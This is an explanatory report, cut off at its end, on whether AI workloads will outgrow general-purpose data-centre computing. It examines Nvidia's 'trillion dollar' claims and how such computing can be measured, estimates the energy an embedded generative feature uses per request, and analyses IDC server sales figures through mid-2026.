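# Whether AI Workloads Will Dwarf General-Purpose Computing

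## What does the claim say, and how could it be measured?

AI workloads are the computing used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. General-purpose computing is the older kind, such as databases, websites, payroll and email. In May 2023 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted that companies would put generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) into everything they sell, and that the world's data centres would switch to a different sort of chip as they did so. People who finance data centres or supply them with electricity now have to guess how far that change will go. One guess is that AI will dwarf general-purpose computing.

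### The machines

A data centre is a building full of computers that work for people somewhere else. These computers, called servers, answer requests over a network, and each is typically a flat metal box that slides into a rack. When someone checks a bank balance on a phone, a server finds the account and sends back the balance. A few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, run the largest data centres and are called hyperscalers.

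The main chip in an ordinary server is the central processing unit, or CPU. It has a limited number of powerful cores, each of which runs through a list of instructions very fast, including instructions that depend on earlier results. To handle a payment, for example, a core might find the customer, check the balance, and refuse the payment if the balance is too low. An accelerator is much less flexible but can do a great many similar calculations at once. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for drawing video games, and several hyperscalers now design AI accelerators of their own. An accelerated server has accelerators as well as CPUs, and the CPUs fetch data and supply the accelerators with work. A non-accelerated server has only CPUs.

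Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, suit accelerators because most of their work is one simple operation repeated. Each layer of a network turns a list of input numbers $x$ into a list of output numbers $y$. Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$, with a small adjustment afterwards. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights $w$. Each weight requires one multiplication, and no multiplication depends on the result of another. A CPU can do a fair number of these multiplications at the same time, but a GPU devotes most of its circuitry to them. Language models repeat this step through dozens of layers for every token, the unit of text they read or write (about three quarters of an English word).

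Training adjusts a neural network's weights until it performs well, and inference runs the trained network to answer a request. A 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Fortune's *The ‘jaw dropping’ guidance heard around the world* (2023), put the advantage of AI chips over CPUs in both tasks at tens to thousands of times. That advantage applies to AI algorithms, and Gary Grossman, writing in VentureBeat about the rush to buy GPUs, pointed out that most existing business applications would gain little from a GPU's parallel execution.

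### The claim of May 2023

In the quarterly results that NVIDIA (2023) released on 24 May, Huang predicted that a "trillion dollars of installed global data center infrastructure" would move from general-purpose to accelerated computing as companies raced to apply generative AI "into every product, service and business process". On that day's earnings call, in remarks carried by Fortune, he explained that the trillion came from the world spending roughly $250 billion a year, over about four years, on equipment that ran almost entirely on CPUs. In the same answer, he said the world would rebuild its data centres around accelerated computing over about ten years. Nvidia's release listed the sentence about the trillion dollars among its forward-looking statements, which companies warn investors may turn out wrong.

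The claim combines two predictions, and one could be true without the other. The first is layering, in which companies add new AI work on top of the software they already run. For example, a mail program might gain a button that summarises long threads. The summary runs on an accelerator, while message storage, search and delivery stay on the same CPUs, so total computing grows and the CPU work stays the same. The second is replacement, in which old work moves to new chips. The mail company would be doing this if it moved its message database onto GPUs to save money, even if users never noticed a difference.

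Huang's wording suggests that layering AI onto existing software leads firms to replace CPU servers with accelerators. It might, if firms that buy accelerators for AI then look for other programs to run on them. But a firm could also add AI features for a decade without moving any of its old programs to accelerators. It would then keep its CPU servers and buy new ones as they wore out.

He separated layering from replacement more clearly in August 2023, on the call recorded in Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. He argued that running general-purpose computing at scale had become too expensive, used too much energy and was too slow, so the best course was to "divert the capital investment from general purpose computing" towards generative AI and accelerated computing. He said generative AI would let customers offer new services, which is layering,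 while accelerated computing would take work off the CPUs already in the data centre and cut cost and energy use by an order of magnitude, which is replacement.

Outsiders doubted the replacement half of the claim. Brown (2023) reported in *Nvidia CEO Shares Vision for Overhauling Data Centers* that Bradley Shimmin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expected companies to buy accelerators for demanding training jobs but did not fully accept that data centres must replace all their equipment. The technology writer Ben Thompson, whom VentureBeat quoted, said that CPU programs are easier to write and mostly exist already, so he could not see which companies would take the trouble to convert them. He also noted that if enthusiasm for generative AI left the world with too many GPUs, replacement would help Nvidia because ordinary cloud work could use them.

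### Later versions, and who was making them

Huang returned to the trillion dollars in 2024, but his claim varied. In May he said that companies and countries were working with Nvidia to shift the installed base to accelerated computing (Fortune, 2024). By August he was asking why customers who already had a trillion dollars in general-purpose infrastructure would want to build more of it (Fortune, 2024). The August claim is weaker because it could be true even if every existing program stayed on its current CPU, provided that new spending went elsewhere.

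The fullest restatement came on 19 November 2025, in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), where Huang described three "platform shifts" under way at once:

- Non-AI software such as data processing and engineering simulation is moving from CPUs to GPUs. Huang put cloud spending on such software at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he tied the move to the slowing of Moore's Law, the old pattern in which chips doubled in power about every two years.
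- Generative AI is taking over from older machine-learning methods inside existing products, for example in search ranking, recommendations and the targeting of advertisements.
- AI agents are creating work that did not exist before. An agent is a system in which a model works through many steps and calls on software tools along the way.

The first of these is replacement and the last is new demand, which Huang called "net new". The middle one is harder to classify. A video site that recommends clips with a generative model instead of an older one has changed the method, and usually the chip, behind a feature it already had. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on the same call in late 2025 that moving hyperscalers' current workloads to accelerated computing and generative AI made up roughly half of the company's long-term opportunity.

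Huang opened by mentioning talk of an AI bubble, and Fortune (2025) read the three shifts as his rebuttal to it. He told analysts that hyperscalers could pay for the first two out of their own cash flow, which implies that much of the spending would continue even if agents disappointed. Thompson had described, and doubted, a similar kind of insurance two years earlier.

Nvidia has an interest in the claim because it sells accelerators. Data-centre products brought in $4.28 billion of its $7.19 billion revenue in the quarter before the 2023 prediction. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, they brought in $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion, or 93%, according to the results Nvidia published on 17 November. The growth shows that customers spent on accelerators at a scale few people expected in 2023. It doesn't show whether they were layering or replacing, because Nvidia earns the same from a GPU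 either way. Nvidia now also has an interest in selling CPUs. At a trade show in mid-2026, Huang presented Vera, a CPU that Nvidia designed, as a new source of growth and pointed to a $200 billion CPU market, according to the Chinese-language report 虎嗅网's *英伟达发布自研数据中心CPU Vera，黄仁勋称CPU将成为新增长引擎* (2026).

### By hardware or by purpose

AI can be separated from other computing by hardware, with accelerated servers counted as AI and CPU-only servers as non-AI. It can also be separated by purpose, so that any computing done to train or run AI models counts as AI, whatever chip it uses.

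Classifying by hardware and classifying by purpose give the same answer for a chatbot's model on a GPU or a payroll system on a CPU. They give different answers for a CPU-only server that runs tools for an AI agent. When an agent is fixing a fault in a program, its model runs on an accelerator and decides what to try. Ordinary software on the CPU server searches the files, runs the code and collects the error messages, perhaps hundreds of times before the agent finishes. The server is general-purpose computing by hardware but an AI workload by purpose, since nobody would have needed it without the agent. This case is common enough that Nvidia designed its Vera CPU with it in mind. *Nvidia details Vera CPU for agentic AI workloads* (Hsiao, 2026) lists code execution, tool calls, retrieval and data handling among the jobs that agents rely on the processor for.

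Conversely, some accelerated computing involves no AI, such as engineering simulations on GPUs, which fall under Huang's first shift. The recommendation system is harder to classify because it used machine learning both before and after it moved to GPUs. If the older methods count as AI, the move changed the system's category by hardware but not by purpose.

Statistics mostly classify computing by hardware rather than workload because sellers know which chips went into a server but seldom know what the buyer ran on it. The hardware categories have become harder to separate too. Nvidia sells its Vera CPU alongside GPUs in Vera Rubin systems, and also in CPU racks for scientific modelling, simulation and "agentic science". A count of accelerated servers includes Vera in the first product but not the second. A single CPU rack might run both molecular simulations and an agent's code at different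 times.

### Dollars, machines, electricity and arithmetic

The other choice is what to count. Money is the easiest, and Huang's trillion was counted that way, but prices include the seller's profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, rose from 64.6% in early 2023 to 74.8% in the autumn of 2026. A product that cost the same to make would sell for about 40% more at the later margin. This estimate is rough because the margins cover the whole company and its mix of products changed. Some of the rise in AI's share of spending may therefore reflect higher accelerator prices rather than more computing.

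Counting machines removes price from the measure but creates a worse problem, because the machines are so unequal. An accelerated server often holds eight GPUs and can cost many times as much as an ordinary one, so a count of machines makes AI look small. It also isn't always clear what counts as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 systems link 72 GPUs in one rack to work as a single computer, and a statistician could reasonably count that as one machine or as the 18 separate units inside it.

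Electricity use is a physical quantity that grid planners need to know, but it doesn't reflect gains in efficiency. Kress told analysts in November 2025 that Blackwell, Nvidia's latest generation at the time, did ten times as much work per watt as the earlier H200 chip on one well-known model, DeepSeek-R1. A data centre that replaced H200s with Blackwell chips could serve ten times the AI output with the same amount of electricity. Spending can also rise while electricity use stays the same. Huang estimated on the same call that Nvidia's part of a one-gigawatt data centre had been worth $20–25 billion in the generation before Blackwell and was now about $30 billion, which is 20% to 50% more for the same number of gigawatts.

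The last measure is the number of arithmetic operations, usually multiplications and additions. AI leads on this measure almost by definition, because accelerators are built for arithmetic and ordinary software does little of it. Updating a bank balance, for example, takes one subtraction, and the rest of the work is finding the record, checking it and saving the result safely. A simple count also treats all operations alike, although accelerators often run AI models on numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits and a physics simulation may need 64. Counting operations is useful for comparing one AI system with another, but it is of little use for comparing AI with databases, where dollars and electricity are better guides.

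### Purchases, stock and the word "dwarf"

Each of these measures can apply to what companies buy in a year or to everything they have installed, and the two can differ widely. Suppose companies buy 100 units of ordinary servers a year and keep each for four years, roughly the lifetime implied by Huang's trillion, so that 400 are in use. Accelerators then arrive and make up half of all purchases from the first year on. Under layering, companies buy 100 units of accelerators a year in addition to the 100 units of ordinary servers. Under replacement, accelerators displace half of the ordinary purchases, so companies buy 50 units of each.

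| Year | Layering: ordinary stock | Layering: accelerated stock | Replacement: ordinary stock | Replacement: accelerated stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 (20%) | 350 | 50 (12.5%) |
| 2 | 400 | 200 (33%) | 300 | 100 (25%) |
| 3 | 400 | 300 (43%) | 250 | 150 (37.5%) |
| 4 | 400 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 200 (50%) |

Accelerators make up half of purchases in every year in both worlds, yet at the end of the first year they are a fifth of the stock or less. Their share of sales overstates their share of installed equipment, most of all when the change is recent. By year four they are 50% of the stock in both worlds, although general-purpose computing is as large as ever in one and has halved in the other. To distinguish layering from replacement, one therefore also needs to know whether the general-purpose stock shrank.

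Two dividing lines, four measures and the choice between purchases and stock give sixteen versions of the question, and AI could dwarf general-purpose computing in some of them while falling well short in others. To dwarf it, AI would need much more than half of the total. At three to one, general-purpose computing would still take a quarter, too much to ignore when planning a power station or a chip factory. At ten to one it would take about 9%, and leaving it out would cause a smaller error than most forecasts of data-centre demand already contain. Ten to one is a reasonable threshold, though some readers might settle for five to one. General-purpose computing wouldn't have to shrink for AI to reach that threshold. In the table's layering scenario, the 400 ordinary servers could stay in use indefinitely, and the accelerated stock would have to reach 4,000.

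## How much computation does a generative feature add to an ordinary task?

If companies keep their old software and add AI to it, AI's share of computing depends on how much computation each new feature needs compared with the task it accompanies. For example, employees might open customer records all day in a sales program whose maker has added a "summarise this" button.

### Opening a customer record

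When an employee clicks on a customer's name, their computer sends a short request to a data centre. A web server checks who the employee is and whether they may see this customer, then passes the request to the program that manages records, which queries a database for the entry. The database finds it in a few steps by following an index, a sorted tree of references, instead of searching every customer. It often doesn't need to read from disk, because recently used entries stay in memory. The program then lays out the name, address and recent orders as a page and sends it back.

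Much of the computation goes into passing data around. *Accelerometer*, a study of Facebook's data-centre software, reports that one user query may call several small services in turn, and each must often decompress and convert the incoming message before using it.

A simple request like this one plausibly takes 10 million to 100 million CPU instructions, though that range is assumed rather than measured. A core that runs three billion instructions a second would finish it in 3 to 33 milliseconds.

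### Pressing the button

When the employee presses the button, the program first gathers what the model will need, such as emails, call notes and the order history. It adds an instruction to write one paragraph for a salesperson, then splits the text into tokens. This is ordinary CPU work, perhaps equal to a few more record lookups. The program then sends the tokens to an accelerated server, which may belong to a different company.

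The server first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. All the tokens go through the network's layers together, so the accelerator has many multiplications to do at once, and its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. It also stores some intermediate results for each token, known as the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again later.

Writing the answer, or decoding, is much slower per token than reading the prompt. The model produces one token at a time because each depends on those before it, and the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory for every token. It does only about two operations on each byte of weights, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). For a model that uses 100 billion one-byte weights per token, reading them takes about 21 milliseconds on Nvidia's H200 GPU, which can read 4.8 trillion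 bytes a second and is the reference chip in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026). The arithmetic takes about a tenth of a millisecond, so with a single user the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators reduce this memory traffic by batching, in which the server works on the next token for, say, a hundred users at once and reads the weights from memory once for all of them. Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, which differs for every user. The part of the model that uses the cache therefore remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, an open model, needs roughly 100 times as much memory traffic per operation when writing a response as when reading a prompt.

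Memory speed isn't always the limit, though. In tests for *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), small models serving one user at a time reached about 81% of peak memory bandwidth on Nvidia's modest L4 chip but only 27% on its much faster H100, where something else was the limit.

### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb gives the size of the whole call:

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

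Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, and the 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which is small for short prompts but grows quickly as prompts get longer.

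Say the model has 100 billion active parameters. That is what the research group Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* Say also that the customer's emails and notes come to 2,000 tokens, about 1,500 words, and the summary to 500. Then

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times (2{,}000 + 500) = 5 \times 10^{14}$$

operations, and four-fifths of them go on reading. Opening the record took $10^7$ to $10^8$ instructions. On this count the summary is 5 million to 50 million times bigger.

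### The same request in energy and money

That ratio exaggerates the difference, because an accelerator needs far less energy per operation than a CPU core needs per instruction. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed that it manages a tenth of that in practice, mainly because of memory limits, so the $10^{14}$ operations of writing take one second on one chip. Reading uses the chip more fully, and Garland and Heneghan assumed 40% of peak speed, which gives about one second for reading too. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 draws roughly 1,050 watts in use, including its share of the server and the building. Two seconds of use therefore takes about 2,100 joules, or 0.6 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt bulb for three and a half minutes.

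This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI estimated that a typical short question with a 500-token answer uses 0.3 Wh, a tenth of a widely repeated 2023 estimate, and that a question with a 10,000-token prompt uses 2.5 Wh. As a check, linear interpolation between Epoch AI's two figures gives about 0.7 Wh for a 2,000-token prompt.

Suppose the record lookup runs on a 64-core server that draws 640 watts, or 10 watts per core. Suppose also that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, as Epoch AI assumed, and a CPU core for 10 cents an hour.

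| | Opening the record | Writing the summary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or operations | $10^7$ to $10^8$ | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | 5 million to 50 million |
| Energy | 0.03 to 0.3 joules | 2,100 joules | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| Rental cost | $0.0000001 to $0.000001 | $0.001 | 1,200 to 12,000 |
| Processor time | 3 to 33 milliseconds of one core | 2 seconds of one GPU | 60 to 600 |

The energy gap is nearly 800 times smaller than the arithmetic gap. A CPU core spends most of its energy fetching instructions, working out which one comes next and finding the data, while an accelerator issues one instruction to many arithmetic units. The first row also compares different things, since a single CPU instruction can do 16 or more multiplications if the programmer has arranged the data to allow it.

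Even so, the summary uses thousands of times as much energy as the page it appears on. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than in the table, because ordinary servers sit idle for much of the day and the table omits the storage and database software that a record also needs. The summary costs only about a tenth of a cent.

The ratio would be very different for a web search, which takes much more conventional computing. A search engine spreads each query over many servers, each holding part of its index, and then ranks what they find. Google said in 2009 that a search used about 0.3 Wh. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in the Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, called that figure dated and probably too high for today, but knew of no newer one. If the figure still holds, adding a generative answer that uses 0.3 Wh would double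 the energy of a search. If a search now uses only a tenth as much, adding the same answer would multiply the total by eleven. Conventional services vary even within one company. *SoftSKU* examined seven of Facebook's main services and found that they made very different demands on the processor and the operating system.

### Measured energy per request

The most useful measurement comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated the energy the company's Gemini assistant uses per prompt. They listed every model behind the assistant, including the small ones that classify and route prompts, and matched the models to the machines running them. They measured power at those machines' power supplies, recorded how long each machine sat idle waiting for traffic, and added a share for cooling and other building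 overheads. They then divided the energy by the number of prompts, over periods of at least a day.

The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. Active accelerators used 0.14 Wh (58%) of that, and the CPUs and memory in the same servers used 0.06 Wh (25%). Idle machines accounted for 10% and overheads for 8%. Classifying energy use by hardware still counts the share used by these ordinary processors and memory as AI, because they sit inside accelerated servers.

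The estimate depended heavily on what the researchers counted. When they counted only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the same prompt used 0.10 Wh. Outside tests often count roughly the same things, so they tend to miss more than half of the energy a live service uses. Google's broader figure still leaves out training, data storage, outside networks and the user's own device, and it doesn't cover image or video generation (Axios, *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*, 2025).

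The 0.24 Wh median is one model's average energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by their average energy per prompt and took the average of the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small share of prompts, with very long texts or little-used models, raised the overall mean and made it unstable. The method is a fair way to describe a typical user but a poor way to estimate a power bill, which depends on the mean.

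Garland and Heneghan built a model of large-scale AI serving to estimate the gap between median and mean electricity use per request. The model assumes two operations per active parameter and includes limits on memory speed. Its predictions were within a factor of two for 12 of 13 published speed tests that they had not used to tune it. The median request in the model used 0.30 Wh, close to Google's figure, but the mean was 0.80 Wh, and the heaviest tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity. These numbers depend on the mix of tasks they chose, which they describe as illustrative.

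Garland and Heneghan's figures for separate tasks are probably more useful here. A chat message averaged 0.26 Wh and a question about a long document 0.32 Wh. Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt, averaged 0.86 Wh, with a median of 0.46 Wh. They used retrieval to represent AI embedded in other applications, which includes the summary button. The button's 0.6 Wh falls between the median and the mean for retrieval. Retrieval uses more energy than a long document because energy in their model depends on the number of tokens assigned to each task.

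Direct measurements of embedded features are scarcer. Garland and Heneghan noted that Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its 365 office software leaves out Copilot, the software's built-in AI assistant. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses more than 2,400 test runs to estimate energy per token for closed models, matching each to the open models it most resembles. It does not show how many tokens an office program sends.

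*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured GPU energy use directly for 46 open models on seven kinds of task, using H100 and newer B200 chips and software that companies use to serve customers. An ordinary text conversation took an average of 184 joules (0.05 Wh) per response. Multiplying by 1.72, the ratio of total to accelerator energy in Google's data, gives about 0.09 Wh, well below Google's median. The gap is unsurprising because the tests used each model's most efficient settings.

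### What moves the figure

Reasoning adds more computation than any other text feature. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and the user may see few of them or none. When Chung and colleagues gave models hard problems with reasoning switched on, the average response took 4,625 joules, 25 times as much as a conversational response. It had ten times as many tokens, and each token took more energy because the caches for long responses fill the accelerator's memory and leave room for fewer users at once. Within a single model, Qwen 3 32B, the energy per response rose from 95 joules to 2,192.

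A longer answer uses more energy in total, but not always more per token. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) divides a request's energy use into a fixed amount for reading the prompt and an amount for each token written, so a longer answer can spread the fixed amount over more tokens.

Suppose the summary button used a reasoning model that wrote 5,000 hidden tokens before the 500 visible ones. Total operations would triple, to $1.5 \times 10^{15}$. Energy would rise about sixfold, to 3.5 Wh, because writing tokens uses the chip inefficiently and all the extra tokens are written. Oviedo and colleagues found a median of 3.9 Wh for answers of about that length, against 0.31 Wh for ordinary answers. They estimate that a service handling a billion queries a day would need 0.7 gigawatt-hours a day if all the answers were ordinary, and 1.7 if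 a tenth were long.

Energy use rises faster than prompt length. Epoch AI's 10,000-token prompt, about the length of a magazine article, needed 2.5 Wh. A 100,000-token prompt needed almost 40 Wh, nearly sixteen times the energy for ten times the text, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows faster than the number of tokens. Epoch AI thought better algorithms could reduce the larger figure considerably. In a chat, the server needs to process the document only once if it keeps its cache for later questions.

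A feature that looks at pictures also uses more energy. In tests by Chung and colleagues, image inputs raised the energy per token by between 10% and a factor of five, and video inputs raised it by up to a factor of fifteen. Ordinary processors caused part of the increase, because the CPU had to cut the pictures into tiles first, and with a small model it couldn't do so fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Generating video uses far more energy, at 26,000 to 1.16 million joules per clip, or about 7 to 320 Wh for the GPUs alone. One clip from the most energy-intensive model uses as much energy as several hundred summaries.

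Many embedded features don't need a large model, and smaller models clearly use less energy. The software developer Simon Willison quoted press figures from 2025 of 114 joules for a response from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 6,706 joules for the version with 405 billion. Those numbers look doubtful, since Oviedo and colleagues put the larger model at 0.39 Wh, or about 1,400 joules, but they also found that it used about four times as much energy as the 70-billion version. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also save energy. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen model with about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active needed less than a third of the energy per token of one that uses all of its 32 billion. A program's maker could reasonably try a small model for summaries and send only the difficult ones to a large model. Better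 chips and software are also cutting the energy each of these options uses.

The maker can also save energy by having the program prepare summaries overnight, when nobody is waiting and the server can handle them in large batches. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five but slowed responses.

The maker's most important decision may be when to run the model. At a million page views a day, the pages themselves would use less than 0.1 kilowatt-hours, based on the table. The summaries would use 12 kilowatt-hours if employees pressed the button on one view in fifty, and 600 if the program wrote a new summary every time anyone opened a record. If people open each record twenty times between changes, the program can save one summary and show it twenty times, which cuts the 600 kilowatt-hours to 30. Reading the saved text is just another database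 lookup. A search engine can save even more on popular questions, since thousands of people may see the same stored answer, whereas few people read a note about one customer.

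## What do server sales and electricity use show so far?

Writing an AI summary may use thousands of times as much energy as opening the page it appears on, but the effect on data centres depends on how many accelerators companies have bought for such work. The fullest public record comes from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market-research firm that estimates worldwide server sales every quarter. IDC sorts servers by hardware and splits accelerated ones into GPU servers and "other accelerated" servers, which use other accelerators, such as Google-designed AI chips. If a customer adds a GPU to a plain server after buying it, IDC still counts the server as non-accelerated.

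As of early December 2026, IDC's latest published server figures covered April to June. The third-quarter figures may be only days away, because the previous year's came out on 11 December (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025*).

### The squeeze on ordinary servers in 2023 and 2024

In 2022, the last year before the rush for GPUs, cloud data centre operators spent $87.7 billion on servers and storage and everyone else spent $66.7 billion, according to IDC (2023), for a total of $154.4 billion. Servers probably made up about $123 billion of that, assuming their share was four-fifths, as it was in the last quarter of 2023.

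During 2023 companies bought far fewer servers and paid much more for each. The Next Platform's *How Long Before AI Servers Take Over The Market?* quotes IDC figures showing that shipments fell 10% in the first quarter and 19.9% in the second, compared with a year earlier, while the average price rose 29% in the second. The research firm Omdia, in Data Center Knowledge's *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, expected 11.4 million shipments for the year, 19% fewer than in 2022. Average prices can rise this much even if no product becomes more expensive. A company that buys one GPU server for $300,000 instead of thirty ordinary ones at $10,000 each spends the same money on a thirtieth of the machines.

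Some of the missing purchases were cancelled or postponed to pay for AI. Hsiao's *Global server market, 4Q 2023* reported that American cloud companies' purchases of AI servers in the second half of 2023 squeezed their budgets for general-purpose ones. But sales of general-purpose servers would probably have been weak that year anyway. The Next Platform thought hyperscalers were still using up equipment they had bought late in 2022. Kuba Stolarski of IDC, quoted in the abstract of IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Shares, 2023*, described the market outside accelerated computing as "in severe decline" because business customers felt pressed to decide about AI while fearing a recession. Nobody seems to have worked out how much each cause contributed. Hsiao expected the cloud companies to start a new round of general-purpose purchases in early 2024, which fits a delay better than a permanent switch.

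Spending on ordinary servers probably stayed low through 2024, though the evidence is indirect. IDC estimates spending on AI infrastructure separately, at $153 billion in 2024 and $318 billion in 2025, of which only about 2% is storage (*AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026*, 2026). *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts all server sales in 2025 at $444.1 billion, up 80.4%, which implies about $246 billion in 2024. Subtracting the AI servers leaves roughly $97 billion for everything else in 2024 and $134 billion in 2025.

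If a tenth of the $123 billion spent on servers in 2022 went to AI servers, which is a guess, then about $111 billion went to other servers. On that assumption, spending on other servers was about an eighth below its 2022 level in 2024 and passed that level in 2025. The dip could be much smaller or larger, because its size depends on that guess and on subtracting one IDC series from another.

IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 91% During the Fourth Quarter of 2024* (2025) reports that GPU servers brought in more than half of server revenue in 2024, and that their fourth-quarter sales were 2.9 times those of a year earlier. If GPU servers made up half of the $77.3 billion in server revenue that quarter, they had made up about a third of the $40.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2023.

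### The accelerated share since 2025

*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gave revenue of $87.4 billion for GPU servers and $27.5 billion for other accelerated servers. Non-accelerated servers must account for the remaining $51.4 billion, or 31%. GPU server revenue grew 28.1% from a year earlier, which implies $68.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 ($87.4 billion ÷ 1.281). By the same calculation, revenue from other accelerated servers grew 237.6% from about $8.1 billion.

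*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives enough data to repeat the calculation for the first quarter.

| Quarter | All servers ($bn) | GPU ($bn) | Other accelerated ($bn) | Non-accelerated ($bn) | Accelerated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 94.1 | 55.2 | 8.0 | 30.9 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | 109.4 | 68.2 | 8.1 | 33.0 | 70% |
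| Q1 2026 | 122.6 | 68.9 | 17.7 | 36.0 | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | 166.3 | 87.4 | 27.5 | 51.4 | 69% |

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue from accelerated servers grew about 50%, and revenue from non-accelerated servers grew about 56%. The accelerated share stayed near 69% in a year of record AI spending. A one-point change in that share means little because IDC revises its data. For example, IDC first estimated server revenue for the last quarter of 2024 at $77.3 billion, but a year later it put the figure at $82.2 billion.

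The first-quarter row is less certain than the second. Seminara and Fernandez wrote that non-accelerated revenue had declined slightly from a year earlier, but their totals and growth rates imply a rise of about 17%. They may have compared against a different version of the 2025 data. If revenue was flat, the accelerated share was about 62% in early 2025 and rose by nine points over the following year. The second-quarter figure can be checked in a way the first can't, because IDC also published the growth in non-accelerated units (16.7%) and prices (33.5%). Multiplying 1.167 by 1.335 gives 1.56, which matches the 56% growth obtained by subtraction.

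Custom chips accounted for most of the change within the accelerated category. GPU servers fell from 62% of all server revenue to 53%, while other accelerated servers rose from 7% to 17%. This shift reduced Nvidia's share but does not affect whether accelerators as a whole are overtaking CPUs.

Buyers spend about 2.2 times as much on new accelerated servers as on new non-accelerated ones, well short of the ten-to-one ratio that would count as dwarfing.

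### What prices do to the share

Much of the growth in revenue from ordinary servers came from higher prices. The average non-accelerated server cost about $9,800 in the second quarter of 2025 and nearly $13,000 a year later. Unit sales rose 16.7%, which would have brought in $38.5 billion if prices hadn't changed. Actual revenue was $51.4 billion, so higher prices account for about $13 billion of the $18 billion increase.

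Server makers mostly blamed memory. Every server needs DRAM, the fast working memory that holds data while programs run, and most use NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Both became scarce and expensive in 2026. Accelerators add to the shortage because they use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM and comes from the same few manufacturers. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro said in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Data Centre IT Semiconductor Revenue Surges 116%* that DRAM contributed more to the growth in data-centre component revenue in the first quarter than any other component, including AI accelerators. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026), updated in October, forecasts that memory prices will keep rising until at least the second half of 2027.

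The AI boom makes general-purpose computing look bigger in dollars, because a company replacing its payroll server pays more for a similar machine. Some of the increase may come from customers choosing more memory or faster processors, which also raises the average price. IDC doesn't separate higher prices for similar machines from purchases of better ones. Stolarski and colleagues also thought buyers were ordering early to avoid later price rises and shortages, which would raise unit sales now and lower them later.

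The average price of a GPU server rose 43.6%, from about $118,600 to $170,200, while the number sold fell 10.8%. Dividing revenue by price gives about 514,000 GPU servers sold in the second quarter of 2026, compared with some 4 million non-accelerated ones. Roughly one in nine servers sold was a GPU server, but these accounted for more than half of revenue. Total shipments grew 15.4%, slightly more than GPU and non-accelerated servers can explain, so other accelerated servers must have added at least 100,000 units or so.

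Customers almost certainly didn't buy fewer GPUs. A buyer can get 72 GPUs in nine traditional servers or in a single NVL72 rack, which a statistician might count as one server or eighteen. IDC's average price suggests that it counts eighteen, because a full rack costs millions of dollars, but its published definitions don't make this clear.

Buyers have been moving to racks quickly. Nvidia's racks use CPUs based on designs from Arm, while older GPU servers mostly use x86 chips from Intel or AMD. According to IDC's July release, sales of accelerated x86 servers fell from $51.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while sales of accelerated servers with other CPUs rose from $29.8 billion to $53.0 billion. A fall in the number of units sold may therefore reflect only a change in how the hardware is packaged.

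The same change can make headlines about CPUs misleading. *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (Shilov, 2026) could be misread as describing a revolution in ordinary servers. About nine-tenths of non-x86 server revenue in that quarter, $53.0 billion of $58.7 billion, came from machines whose main purpose was to run accelerators.

### Counting the same sales by purpose

IDC's separate AI infrastructure series is meant to count by purpose. Fernandez (2026) calls it a "workload-based view", so it should include CPU-only servers that companies buy for AI work. It gives a slightly higher share than the count by hardware, at least for 2025.

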